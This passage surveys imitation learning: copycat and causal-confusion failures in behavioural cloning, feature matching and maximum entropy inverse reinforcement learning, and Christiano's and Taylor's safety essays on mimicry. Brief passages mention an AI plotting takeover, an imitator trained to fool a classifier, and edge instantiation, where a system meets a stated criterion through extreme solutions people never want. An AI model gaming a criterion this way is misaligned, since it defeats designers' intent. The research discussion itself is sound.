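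Their proof uses two systems that cannot be told apart from the recordings, each with its own demonstrator. The actions that keep one system steady upset the other. Doing nothing would keep both steady, but it would be a poor imitation of either demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. But sending the system zeros or random noise eventually beat every trained imitator. The researchers designed this system to be hard, and the walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth in error. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also remove the problem. Because a better learning procedure cannot help, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements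 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) looks for remedies in committing to several actions at once and collecting more varied data.

### Better prediction, worse driving

In all of these results, lowering the error on the recordings helps at least somewhat. But an imitator can also drive worse because its predictions improved.

De Haan and colleagues give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well, because braking usually lasts for many steps. It fails on the road, because the light never comes on until the network brakes. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to look at what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call this mistake causal misidentification, though "causal confusion", from their paper's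 title, has become the more common name.

To test the idea, they trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The networks in each pair were identical except that one could also see the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the number scored lower in the game even though it had a lower prediction error.

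Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) study the most common form of this failure, which they call the copycat problem, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. When a driver waits at a red light and then pulls away on green, an imitator that repeats the driver's previous action is right at every step except the one where the driver pulls away. If the imitator were driving, it would keep repeating its own previous action and never pull away.

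This can happen even when the previous action isn't shown on the screen, because a network can often infer it from two successive observations. Wen and colleagues trained imitators on six simulated robots, showing them the joint positions but not the joint speeds. They measured how well a robot's last nine actions predicted its next one. For the Hopper robot, the squared error was 0.0086 for the demonstrator and 0.0011 for the imitator, so the imitator repeated itself far more. Some of the imitators trained on a running robot never started to move.

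Their remedy adds a second network, an adversary, trained to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal features. The imitator learns to prevent this by discarding from those features any information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already provide. The table compares the results for Hopper with those from an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, reproduced by de Haan and colleagues, in which imitators drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

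| Task | Imitator | Error on recorded data | Performance in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | sees its own past positions | 0.834 (perplexity) | 6.5 collisions, 2.9 interventions |
| Driving | doesn't see them | 0.989 (perplexity) | 3.4 collisions, 1.3 interventions |
| Hopper | plain cloning | 0.00089 (squared error) | reward of 293 |
| Hopper | cloning with the adversary | 0.00948 (squared error) | reward of 683 |

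In both tasks, the imitator that predicted better performed worse. In Hopper, the imitator with ten times the error earned more than twice the reward. The collision counts vary a lot between runs, but the car without the history also drove almost twice as far. History can still help. In five of Wen and colleagues' six robot tasks, plain cloning from two observations earned more than cloning from one, because a single observation doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

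De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find which subset to use by letting the network act and recording the rewards, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in selected situations. Choosing the subset by reward worked well after tens of trials. Asking the demonstrator did not work on the Atari games, and the researchers suspect this is because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect proxy for doing well in the game.

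### Is it really confusion about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause that distorts the apparent relation between two things, and it causes problems when the learner can't observe it. Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder in these experiments, because the learner observes the previous situation and action. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the demonstrator's policy, cloning would find the right policy.

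They blame covariate shift, meaning that the situations the imitator meets in use differ from those in its training data. Feedback makes the shift worse. A car that has learned to repeat its last action brakes once by mistake, brakes again because it just braked, and soon stops where no demonstrator ever stopped.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues report that plain cloning does well on the usual simulated benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 5,349 on a walking task, compared with the demonstrator's 5,496, and 4,605 on a running task, compared with the demonstrator's 4,487. Earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning, but Spencer and colleagues say they got reasonable ones by using better optimisation and different networks. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show the problems that occur on real roads.

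The two diagnoses suggest different cures. If the trouble is a misleading input, the designer should find it and remove its influence. If the trouble is covariate shift, the designer should change which recorded steps count. Spencer and colleagues propose to multiply the penalty at each recorded step by

(how often the imitator visits the situation) / (how often the demonstrator did)

so that a situation the imitator reaches ten times as often counts ten times as much. This gives up the equal weights of plain cloning. It requires a simulator, to find out where the imitator goes, and demonstrations that include every such situation at least occasionally. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would do harm even with unlimited data. But neither side disputes the finding that an imitator can match the recordings closely and still drive badly.

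### The copycat problem in 2025 and 2026

Copycat planners, which only extend a car's past movement, are hard to detect with recorded driving, because where a car goes next depends heavily on how it is already moving. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test in which past movement no longer reveals where the car should go. They take one second of a car's recorded movement from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real traffic scenes, and search the map for other places the car could have gone by turning, changing lane or carrying on. The planner then has to reach each of these destinations, starting from the same second of movement. A copycat can reach at most the ones that happen to lie ahead.

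Most of the new destinations have no recorded drive to compare with, so the planner needs another standard of success. Zhou and colleagues combine imitation with reinforcement learning on a reward they wrote by hand, and report that this makes the planner safer and more adaptable. The reward's point values are debatable, but they are explicit. The planner gets 10 points for reaching the destination. It loses up to 1 point per step for coming within a metre of another vehicle, and up to 2 for leaving the road.

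In the most recent case, robots learn from human corrections. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves a large pretrained robot model unchanged and adds a small network to correct it. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. The small network then learns to predict the difference between the operator's action and the action the large model produced.

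Guo and colleagues prove that including the action to be corrected in the small network's input defeats the network's purpose. Suppose the operator moves a joint to 30 degrees in a certain scene, where the large model's action was 34 degrees on one occasion and 27 on another. The correct differences are −4 and +3. A network that receives the large model's action gets both exactly right with the rule "30 minus the large model's action". Adding its output to that action always gives 30, so the large model's contribution cancels out and the small network has learned the operator's whole action in that scene instead of a correction.

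The proof is one line of algebra, and it holds for any penalty on the difference and any amount of data. If b is the intended action, h the operator's action and Δ the network's output, the error in the correction is Δ − (h − b). This equals (b + Δ) − h, the error of an ordinary clone of the operator, so the two training problems have the same solutions. In the earlier copycat cases, repeating the last action was only a good guess, and more varied data could reveal that. More data cannot remove the copying here, because copying the input and cancelling it is part of the exact optimum. In principle, a large enough network with enough data could still become a good clone of the operator, but a small network with a few corrections has to solve from scratch a problem that the large model has already failed at.

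Guo and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. The large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Success fell to 40.0% with a correcting network that took the intended action as input, and rose to 95.0% with one that did not. These figures come from only ten trials per setting. On a real robot inserting plugs into sockets, two hours of corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, compared with 20.0% for a version of DAgger with the same amount of human work.

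The designers of the same system also chose what counts as resemblance. Operators slow down when they make fine adjustments, and a network trained on the plain difference learns to be slow as well. Guo and colleagues decided that an operator's pace comes from the remote control and has nothing to do with the task. They kept the path the operator took but replaced the size of each step with the large model's own. The success rate in the simulated task was 95.0% with this change and 77.5% without it. They were evidently right about the pace for placing a pad, but if the task were carrying a full cup of coffee, the slowness might be the most important part of the demonstration.

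### When the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator

As noted earlier, the guarantee for log loss fails when the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, a problem known as misspecification.

Suppose only two policies are available, and each run has 1,000 steps. The first policy copies the demonstrator perfectly except in a rare kind of run that occurs once in 10,000, where it gives each of the demonstrator's actions a probability of only 1%. The second gets 65% of runs entirely right and goes wrong in the rest. Most people would choose the first, but log loss selects the second. Each step of a rare run adds 4.6 to the first policy's loss, for a total of about 4,600, which averages to 0.46 over all runs. The second policy's average loss is −log 0.65, or 0.43.

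Rohatgi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the policy chosen by log loss is roughly H log W times as far from the demonstrator as the best available policy, measured by squared Hellinger distance. H is the number of steps, and W is the largest ratio between the probability the demonstrator gives to an action and the probability an available policy gives to it. In the example, W is 100 and the factor is about 4,600. If a policy can give zero probability to something the demonstrator does, the factor has no limit. The result also applies to language models trained on text, including by supervised fine-tuning.

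If the demonstrator is itself a model whose probabilities are available, mixing a little of them into the imitator's during training removes the dependence on W. The dependence on H is harder to remove. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that minimises a sum of step-by-step penalties has a worst case in which the factor grows at least in proportion to H. That worst case is rather artificial. The best available policy in it is already extremely close to the demonstrator, so multiplying its error by H does little practical harm.

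A method that compares whole runs can keep the factor from growing with the length of the runs. It compares the available policies with each other and limits how much any single run can count, but it takes too much computation to be practical for large sets of policies. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the dependence on length, even for a simplified kind of language model. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number, though dividing by a larger number takes more computation.

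The limit on each run also changes how much each failure counts. Under log loss, a run that the imitator gets completely wrong counts for more the longer it lasts, so a long, harmless detour can outweigh a short, fatal one. With the limit, each counts as one bad run.

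## From 2004: matching chosen features of behaviour

Behavioural cloning compares the imitator with the demonstrator one action at a time. Another family of methods compares overall features of the behaviour, such as how much of a drive the car spends in each lane. The best-known early version is in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They note that a driver trades off many things, including speed, following distance, staying far from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although they could both drive, they could not say how much weight each of these deserved. They therefore assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward that is a weighted sum of features a designer can list, and used the data to determine the weights. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

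### How apprenticeship learning works

The feature map φ turns each situation s into a list of k numbers between 0 and 1. One of them might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The feature averages of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

where the sum runs over the time steps t, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over many runs. The same sum, averaged over the recorded trajectories, gives the demonstrator's feature averages, μ_E. The algorithm makes no other use of the demonstrations.

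If the reward in each situation is w·φ(s), meaning each feature times its weight, added up, then the expected total reward of a policy is w·μ(π). The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, for which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than a small number ε.
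4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the policy that earns the most reward under w, compute its feature averages and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate the demonstrator's feature averages from those of the earlier policies. The weights it finds show where the imitator still differs most, and the next policy reduces that difference. At the end, the designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the imitator can choose one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its overall averages within ε of the demonstrator's.

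Abbeel and Ng prove that such an imitator does almost as well as the demonstrator. Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s), where w* has length at most 1. The difference in total reward is then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| = |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The double bars stand for length. The first inequality holds because multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results never gives more than the product of their lengths. Nobody has to know w*, and the weights the algorithm finds may be quite different from it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the guarantee in this form. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later interpreted the method as a form of mimicry.

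This guarantee covers only rewards that can be expressed with the listed features, while the guarantee for log loss described earlier covers every possible quality score. In return, the method needs less data. Abbeel and Ng tested it in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, with one feature for each of 64 regions. It came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few trajectories, while methods that copied the demonstrator's actions needed far more. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried any reward.

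### A feature that nobody listed

Suppose a designer wants a car to learn to drive through a town and lists two features, speed and lane position, but not clearance from pedestrians. The table gives each driver's averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights in the true reward, which form a vector of length 0.99.

| | Speed | Lane position | Clearance from pedestrians (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
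| Demonstrator | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Imitator | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| True weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On the listed features, the two drivers are 0.01 apart, so the imitator should lose at most 0.01. But it loses 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.643, more than sixty times as much. This could happen if the demonstrator moves away from the kerb near pedestrians and back towards it on empty stretches, while the imitator does the reverse, since their average lane positions would be almost the same.

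The theorem is still correct, because it applies only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Abbeel and Ng also show that if the features miss part of the reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest value the missing part can take. This bound is reassuring if the missing part is small, but here it carries more weight than either listed feature. The algorithm can't detect the problem, because it stops when the listed features match.

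The guarantee also depends on units, as the distances in the cup example did. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, show this with two features. Suppose the demonstrator averages 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and the imitator matches the second but falls 0.01 short on the first. If the two features matter equally, the imitator earns 98% of the demonstrator's reward. If a unit of the first matters a hundred times as much as a unit of the second, the imitator's reward is the negative of the demonstrator's. The weights in the second case have a length far greater than 1, so limiting the length to 1 assumes that the designer has chosen roughly the right units.

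Neu and Szepesvári propose searching for the reward whose best policy comes closest to the demonstrator's actions. In a small grid world, they replaced the features with random mixtures that could still express the true reward. The average error of Abbeel and Ng's method rose from 0.047 to 0.070, and to 0.247 when they added noise to the features instead. The error of their own method never exceeded 0.017. But the comparison favours their method, because they measured error as the squared difference in action probabilities, which their method minimises and Abbeel and Ng's does not.

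### Nice and nasty drivers

Abbeel and Ng's main experiment used a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could change lanes or drive off the road on either side. Of the 15 features, five recorded which lane or verge the car was in, ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, and none concerned pedestrians.

One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the researcher put avoiding collisions first, and in the "nasty" style, hit as many cars as possible. In another nasty style, the researcher kept to the right-hand verge and returned to the road only to hit cars in the right lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

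| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, imitator | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the imitator reproduced every style, at least qualitatively. Some features matched less closely. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while its imitator spent 32%. They had no true reward to test against, so their evidence is the matching averages and how the driving looked.

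The designers' list made collisions count, but the demonstrations determined whether the imitator avoided them or sought them out. The choice of features therefore only partly determines an agent's values. If a designer leaves collisions off the list, though, the algorithm cannot learn either attitude, however clearly the demonstrator shows it.

### Choosing the least committed match

Many policies can have the same feature averages. Suppose three routes cross a city, with 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway, and a driver always takes the middle one. An imitator matches the driver's average of 5 miles if it always takes the middle route, tosses a coin between the other two, or picks among all three at random.

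Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among them. Of all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature averages, take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The idea is to add no preference that the features don't require. If actions have predictable results, the answer always has the form

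P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where f(τ) is the total of each feature along trajectory τ, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. To find θ, the algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of any feature the imitator shows too little of and lowers the weight of any it shows too much of. Osa and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to choosing, among all distributions of this form, the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The method therefore minimises forward KL, like log loss, but within a family of distributions that the feature list defines.

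In the motorway example, always taking the middle route has an entropy of 0, the coin toss 0.69 and the random choice among all three 1.10. The rule selects the random choice, so the imitator takes the driver's route only one time in three. A designer who cares about consistency could add the square of the motorway mileage as a second feature. This feature averages 25 for the driver, about 42 for the random choice and 50 for the coin toss, so now only the driver's route matches. The entropy principle determines which distribution to use once the features are chosen, but it doesn't determine whether consistency should be one of them.

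The rule also depends on which trajectories count as separate options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. When a different group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right, 41% went left. The exponential formula predicts 23%, because it treats the four paths as separate options. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by giving a trajectory less weight the more near-duplicates it has, and their model's prediction of 47.5% was closer. The correction needs a measure of how similar two trajectories are, which they base on the distance between the trajectories' features.

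### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on roads with each number of lanes, as well as the number of turns of each kind. The models learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

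| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the driver's route score better than every alternative by a clear margin. The turn-by-turn model assigns probabilities separately at each junction, so a route's probability depends on how many junctions it shares with others. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them split only after the first junction, the turn-by-turn model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, whereas maximum entropy gives each a third.

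Maximum entropy did best, but it matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the turn-by-turn model, and it still missed more than a tenth of the route on nearly half the trips. Some of these misses may reflect preferences that no weighting of the 22 features can express. Ziebart and colleagues mention drivers who avoid a certain road only at rush hour or a steep one in winter, but they left time of day and weather to future work, so their model scores a steep road the same in winter as in summer.

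### Longer lists

One way to avoid missing features is to give every combination of situation and action its own feature. Abbeel and Ng note that their method can then express any reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) comes close to this. It describes a reward model with 360 million parameters, including one for each link in the world's road network. The model was trained on 110 million trips using a generalisation of maximum entropy. It increased the share of routes that exactly matched the traveller's by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for scooters and other two-wheelers, compared with using travel times plus hand-tuned penalties.

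In a comparison across nine cities, the choice of features affected how often maximum entropy predicted the exact route. It was right for 45.2% of drives with a weighted sum of general road features, and for 49.2% with a separate weight for every link. In Nottingham, one road was marked as private in the map data because of a gate that is never closed, so drivers were directed onto a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for that link. No general feature could have captured this, because the road was marked incorrectly.

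But a weight for one gate in Nottingham gives no information about gates elsewhere. With a short list of features, an imitator can apply what it has learned to roads that no demonstrator used, and it loses this ability when the list includes everything. Few tasks have 110 million demonstrations to make up for this loss. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls specifying the complete feature set "challenging and often unrealistic".

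Even when the list of features is complete, demonstrations may not show which ones matter to the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it, and the usual methods assume the person doesn't care. The paper's robot looks for features that vary more than they would if someone were controlling them, names them and asks for new demonstrations.

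They tested the request on 12 people with a real robot arm. All the participants already knew that the mug had to stay upright, close to the table and away from the laptop and people. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations slightly improved the reward it learned. When it asked for more demonstrations without naming a feature, or only showed what it had learned so far, the new demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. The new information came from the robot's question, which can only be about features on its list. Merker and colleagues note that designers can write that list by hand, learn it from data or have a language model generate it.

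## 2015 to 2025: what imitation means when an exact copy is impossible

An imitator that matches a list of features can do harm through whatever the list leaves out. In the mid-2010s, some AI safety researchers considered having the system copy everything a person does instead. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, Paul Christiano describes the simplest such system, which he calls a copycat. It predicts what its user would do in its situation, then does that.

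The case for a copycat's safety is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano thinks this rules out most possible catastrophes in an unusually simple and robust way.

He also thinks some obvious objections have answers. A person is never in the machine's exact situation, but can operate the machine by remote control, so that the recorded actions have the same form as the machine's own. A person may also be worse at the task than existing software, for example when steering a robot arm by hand. In that case, the person can give the demonstrations with help from another AI system that handles the basic movements.

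Christiano takes seriously the objection that the machine may be unable to do what the person does. He expects that most realistic systems won't be able to copy a person exactly in any rich domain, because even a machine that is superhuman in many ways can fall short in others.

### Stacking blocks

His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person. Let q be the share of attempts in which the robot fails (a single number here, not a distribution); it succeeds slowly in the remaining 1 − q. Most people would want q to be 0.

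The similarity measures introduced earlier give different results. In the table, a is the ground cost between a slow success and a fast one, and b is the ground cost between a failure and either kind of success.

| Measure | q = 0 | q = 0.05 | q = 1 | Best failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite | infinite | no preference |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | 3.00 | 100% |
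| Jensen-Shannon | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Total variation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | anything from 5% up |
| Wasserstein, a = 1, b = 3 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 5% |
| Wasserstein, a = 3, b = 2 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 100% |

Forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never produces a fast success and the person does. Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does, so it is finite only when the robot's failure rate q is 1. There it equals ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3. The derivative of the Jensen-Shannon divergence with respect to q is ½ ln[q/(q + 0.05)], which is always negative, so the divergence keeps falling until the robot fails every time. Total variation is 1 − q until q reaches 0.05 and stays at 0.95 after that.

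Christiano says that always failing is the best copy by many natural definitions: it makes the robot and the person most likely to do the same thing, it minimises the KL divergence, and it makes the two hardest to tell apart. He is mostly right. If the person fails 5% of the time, the robot fails with probability q, and their attempts are independent, they do the same thing with probability 0.05q, which is highest at q = 1. The KL claim holds only for the reverse KL divergence. Whether always failing makes the two hardest to tell apart depends on how the judge is scored. A judge who sees one attempt and names its source can be right 97.5% of the time for any q of at least 0.05, so always failing is no better than failing 5% of the time. If the judge instead gives probabilities and is scored logarithmically, the relevant measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and always failing is best.

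Forward KL doesn't rank the robot's options here, but it would if the robot managed a fast success in one attempt out of a hundred. Forward KL would then be finite. Failing more often would lower it, because the person sometimes fails, but stacking slowly more often would not, because the person never does that. It would be lowest if the robot failed in the other 99 attempts.

Only the Wasserstein distance can favour a robot that usually succeeds. For failure rates of 5% or more, the cheapest plan matches 5% of the robot's attempts to the person's failures for free. The rest of the robot's failures and all its slow successes have to become fast successes, at a total cost of

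a(1 − q) + b(q − 0.05)

If a is less than b, the best failure rate is 5%, because each slow success has a lower ground cost than the failure that could replace it. If a is greater than b, the best rate is 100%. If a and b are equal, all failure rates from 5% to 100% are equally good. When the ground cost is a true distance, a can't exceed 2b, because going from slow to fast by way of failure has a ground cost of 2b.

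The demonstrations don't settle whether slowness is worse than failure, so someone has to decide. The decision is easy for a tower of blocks. But suppose the demonstrations show car drivers at a junction with fast cross traffic. A driver crosses in three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise waits at the line. The imitator is a loaded lorry that needs ten seconds to cross. The probabilities are the same as before, but a slow crossing is now far worse than waiting, so a should be greater than b and the lorry should never cross. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, which give the wrong answer for the block-stacking robot, give the right one for the lorry.

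Even when a is less than b, the robot copies the person's failures. Reducing the failure rate from 5% to 0 adds 0.05b to the Wasserstein distance, because the person sometimes fails. The designer wants a robot that stacks slowly and never fails, but none of these measures ranks it first. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the robot will only do what the person would, and that we wouldn't want such a guarantee anyway.

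He says the sensible response is to fall back on maximising a score. The score could be based on the outcomes the person seems to want, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or on someone's ratings of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. But he also looked for ways to repair imitation, because he wanted to avoid some of the problems that maximisation might bring.

### Changing the demonstration

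One approach is for the person to behave in a way the machine can copy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* presents this as a game with three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the imitator, and Eva is a classifier that guesses whether Hugh or Arthur made a given attempt. Training rewards Arthur for attempts that Eva attributes to Hugh. Hugh tries to make Eva think he is Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

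With the blocks, Eva would soon learn that three-second towers come from Hugh. Hugh isn't allowed to fail, so he would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur could then match him exactly by stacking slowly every time. Every measure in the table would be zero at q = 0, so the choice between them would no longer matter. But someone still had to decide that finishing the tower mattered more than speed, and in this game that decision is part of the task's definition.

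The method can teach Arthur only what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. In general, the method fails if Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing the task into those Hugh can't manage and those Arthur can't.

Eva must be able to tell success from failure, or Arthur could pass as Hugh without doing the task. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, so Eva's judgments must be clear enough for him to learn from. Christiano suggests detailed feedback, a transparent model, or training Eva to explain its guesses.

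His argument for safety is that only Hugh is trying to achieve anything in the outside world. Training rewards Arthur only for fooling Eva. Hugh is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, Eva will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur will receive less reward.

Playing the game for every decision would take too much human time. Christiano proposes that Arthur normally act alone, but the system occasionally pauses before carrying out an action. Hugh then chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is whose. Because any action might be tested, Arthur picks every action to do well in the test. Christiano reports no experiments with the game and describes it as a partial solution. He is unsure how well it could be extended to tasks beyond the intersection.

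Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the same idea to Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. In these terms, their demonstrator is Hugh, the calculation that finds the weights is Eva, and the reinforcement learner is Arthur. Abbeel and Ng assumed that Arthur can maximise any weighted sum of the features as well as Hugh can, and Christiano's example shows what can happen when that assumption is false.

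Suppose a person playing a video game collects a star in half of all games and averages 0.8 on a feature for the score. The learner can't collect stars, but it has already found a policy that also averages 0.8 on the score. Only the stars still differ, so the algorithm puts all its weight on them and none on the score. The next policy gets no reward for points and pursues stars it can't collect, so it may score very few points even though the learner can match the person's score. A designer could still keep the earlier, better policy, but the algorithm will never report a match because the gap in stars stays at 0.5.

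Christiano's remedy is for the person to stop collecting stars and let the algorithm find new weights. With a weighted sum, the person may spot the problem by reading the weights. The case is harder if the learner moves through the game unlike a human. The person could then control the character through commands such as "move to point X", which an AI assistant would carry out in a machine-like way.

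He suspects that researchers already do something like this informally, by demonstrating tasks that existing systems can do, in ways those systems can copy. If so, they make some decisions about which differences matter before recording begins, and the finished data set doesn't show what they left out.

### Weighting the differences

Another option is to keep the demonstrations unchanged and give more weight to some differences. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, observes that people often care more about some aspects of an imitation than others, so copying them all equally would be inefficient. She suggests two ways to be selective.

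One way to imitate without an exact copy is to match moments, which are averages of chosen quantities. If a person answers questions with a number, the system can predict the mean and variance of the answer and draw its own answer from a bell curve with that mean and variance. This loses everything else about the person's answers. If someone's estimates of how many days repairs will take have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the bell curve gives a negative number of days 16% of the time. Taylor's more ambitious version predicts a reward function for the person and then imitates them by running a somewhat random planner with that reward. This preserves how often the person moves between situations with particular features, much as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning does.

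The other suggestion is to add scoring rules together. A scoring rule gives a predictor points based on the probabilities it assigned and what then happened. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. A sum of proper rules is also proper, whatever positive weights they have. Taylor proposes combining a rule for the probability of the person's actions with one for how well the chosen statistical moments match.

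The block-stacking robot shows what the weights do. Suppose again that it manages a fast success once in a hundred attempts. One rule is log loss on the three outcomes. The other considers only whether the tower stands, and adds the squared difference between the robot's success rate and the person's, multiplied by a weight λ. Leaving out the parts that don't depend on q, the total penalty is

−0.05 ln q + λ(q − 0.05)²

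| Weight λ on the success rate | Failure rate with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 5% |

An exact copy of the person would satisfy each of these rules. The robot can't make an exact copy, so the weight determines whether it fails nearly always or about as often as the person does. A large weight gives effect to the designer's preference for standing towers, but it never takes the failure rate below 5%, because both rules count the person's failures as behaviour to match.

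Taylor warns that it is unclear how safe a selective measure would be, because the system could act dangerously wherever it doesn't do the task as a person would. She is particularly concerned about edge instantiation, in which a system finds an extreme solution that meets the stated criterion but that people would never want. A full copy would avoid such solutions because people do, but a selective measure gives up some of that protection to improve performance on whatever the designer chose.

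### Would a better imitator make the choice irrelevant?

An obvious objection to these examples is that the robot isn't a good enough imitator. Measures that compare full distributions all give an exact copy the best score, so the choice between them should matter less as imitators improve.

This is correct for the block-stacking robot. Suppose it can succeed quickly in only a share c of its attempts, where c is below 95%. Forward KL makes it fail in all the others, so its failure rate is 1 − c. The Wasserstein distance with a below b keeps the failure rate at 5% and makes the remaining attempts slow successes. Under forward KL, the robot fails 99% of the time when c is 1% and 10% of the time when c is 90%. Once c reaches 95%, both measures produce the same behavior.

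But better learning can't change a robot's body, and an imitator can be very close to the person by one measure and far away by another. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in a million attempts. Forward KL is about one millionth, which suggests a nearly perfect copy, but reverse KL is infinite. The Wasserstein distance could be tiny or enormous, depending on the distance someone has assigned between that action and the ones the person takes.

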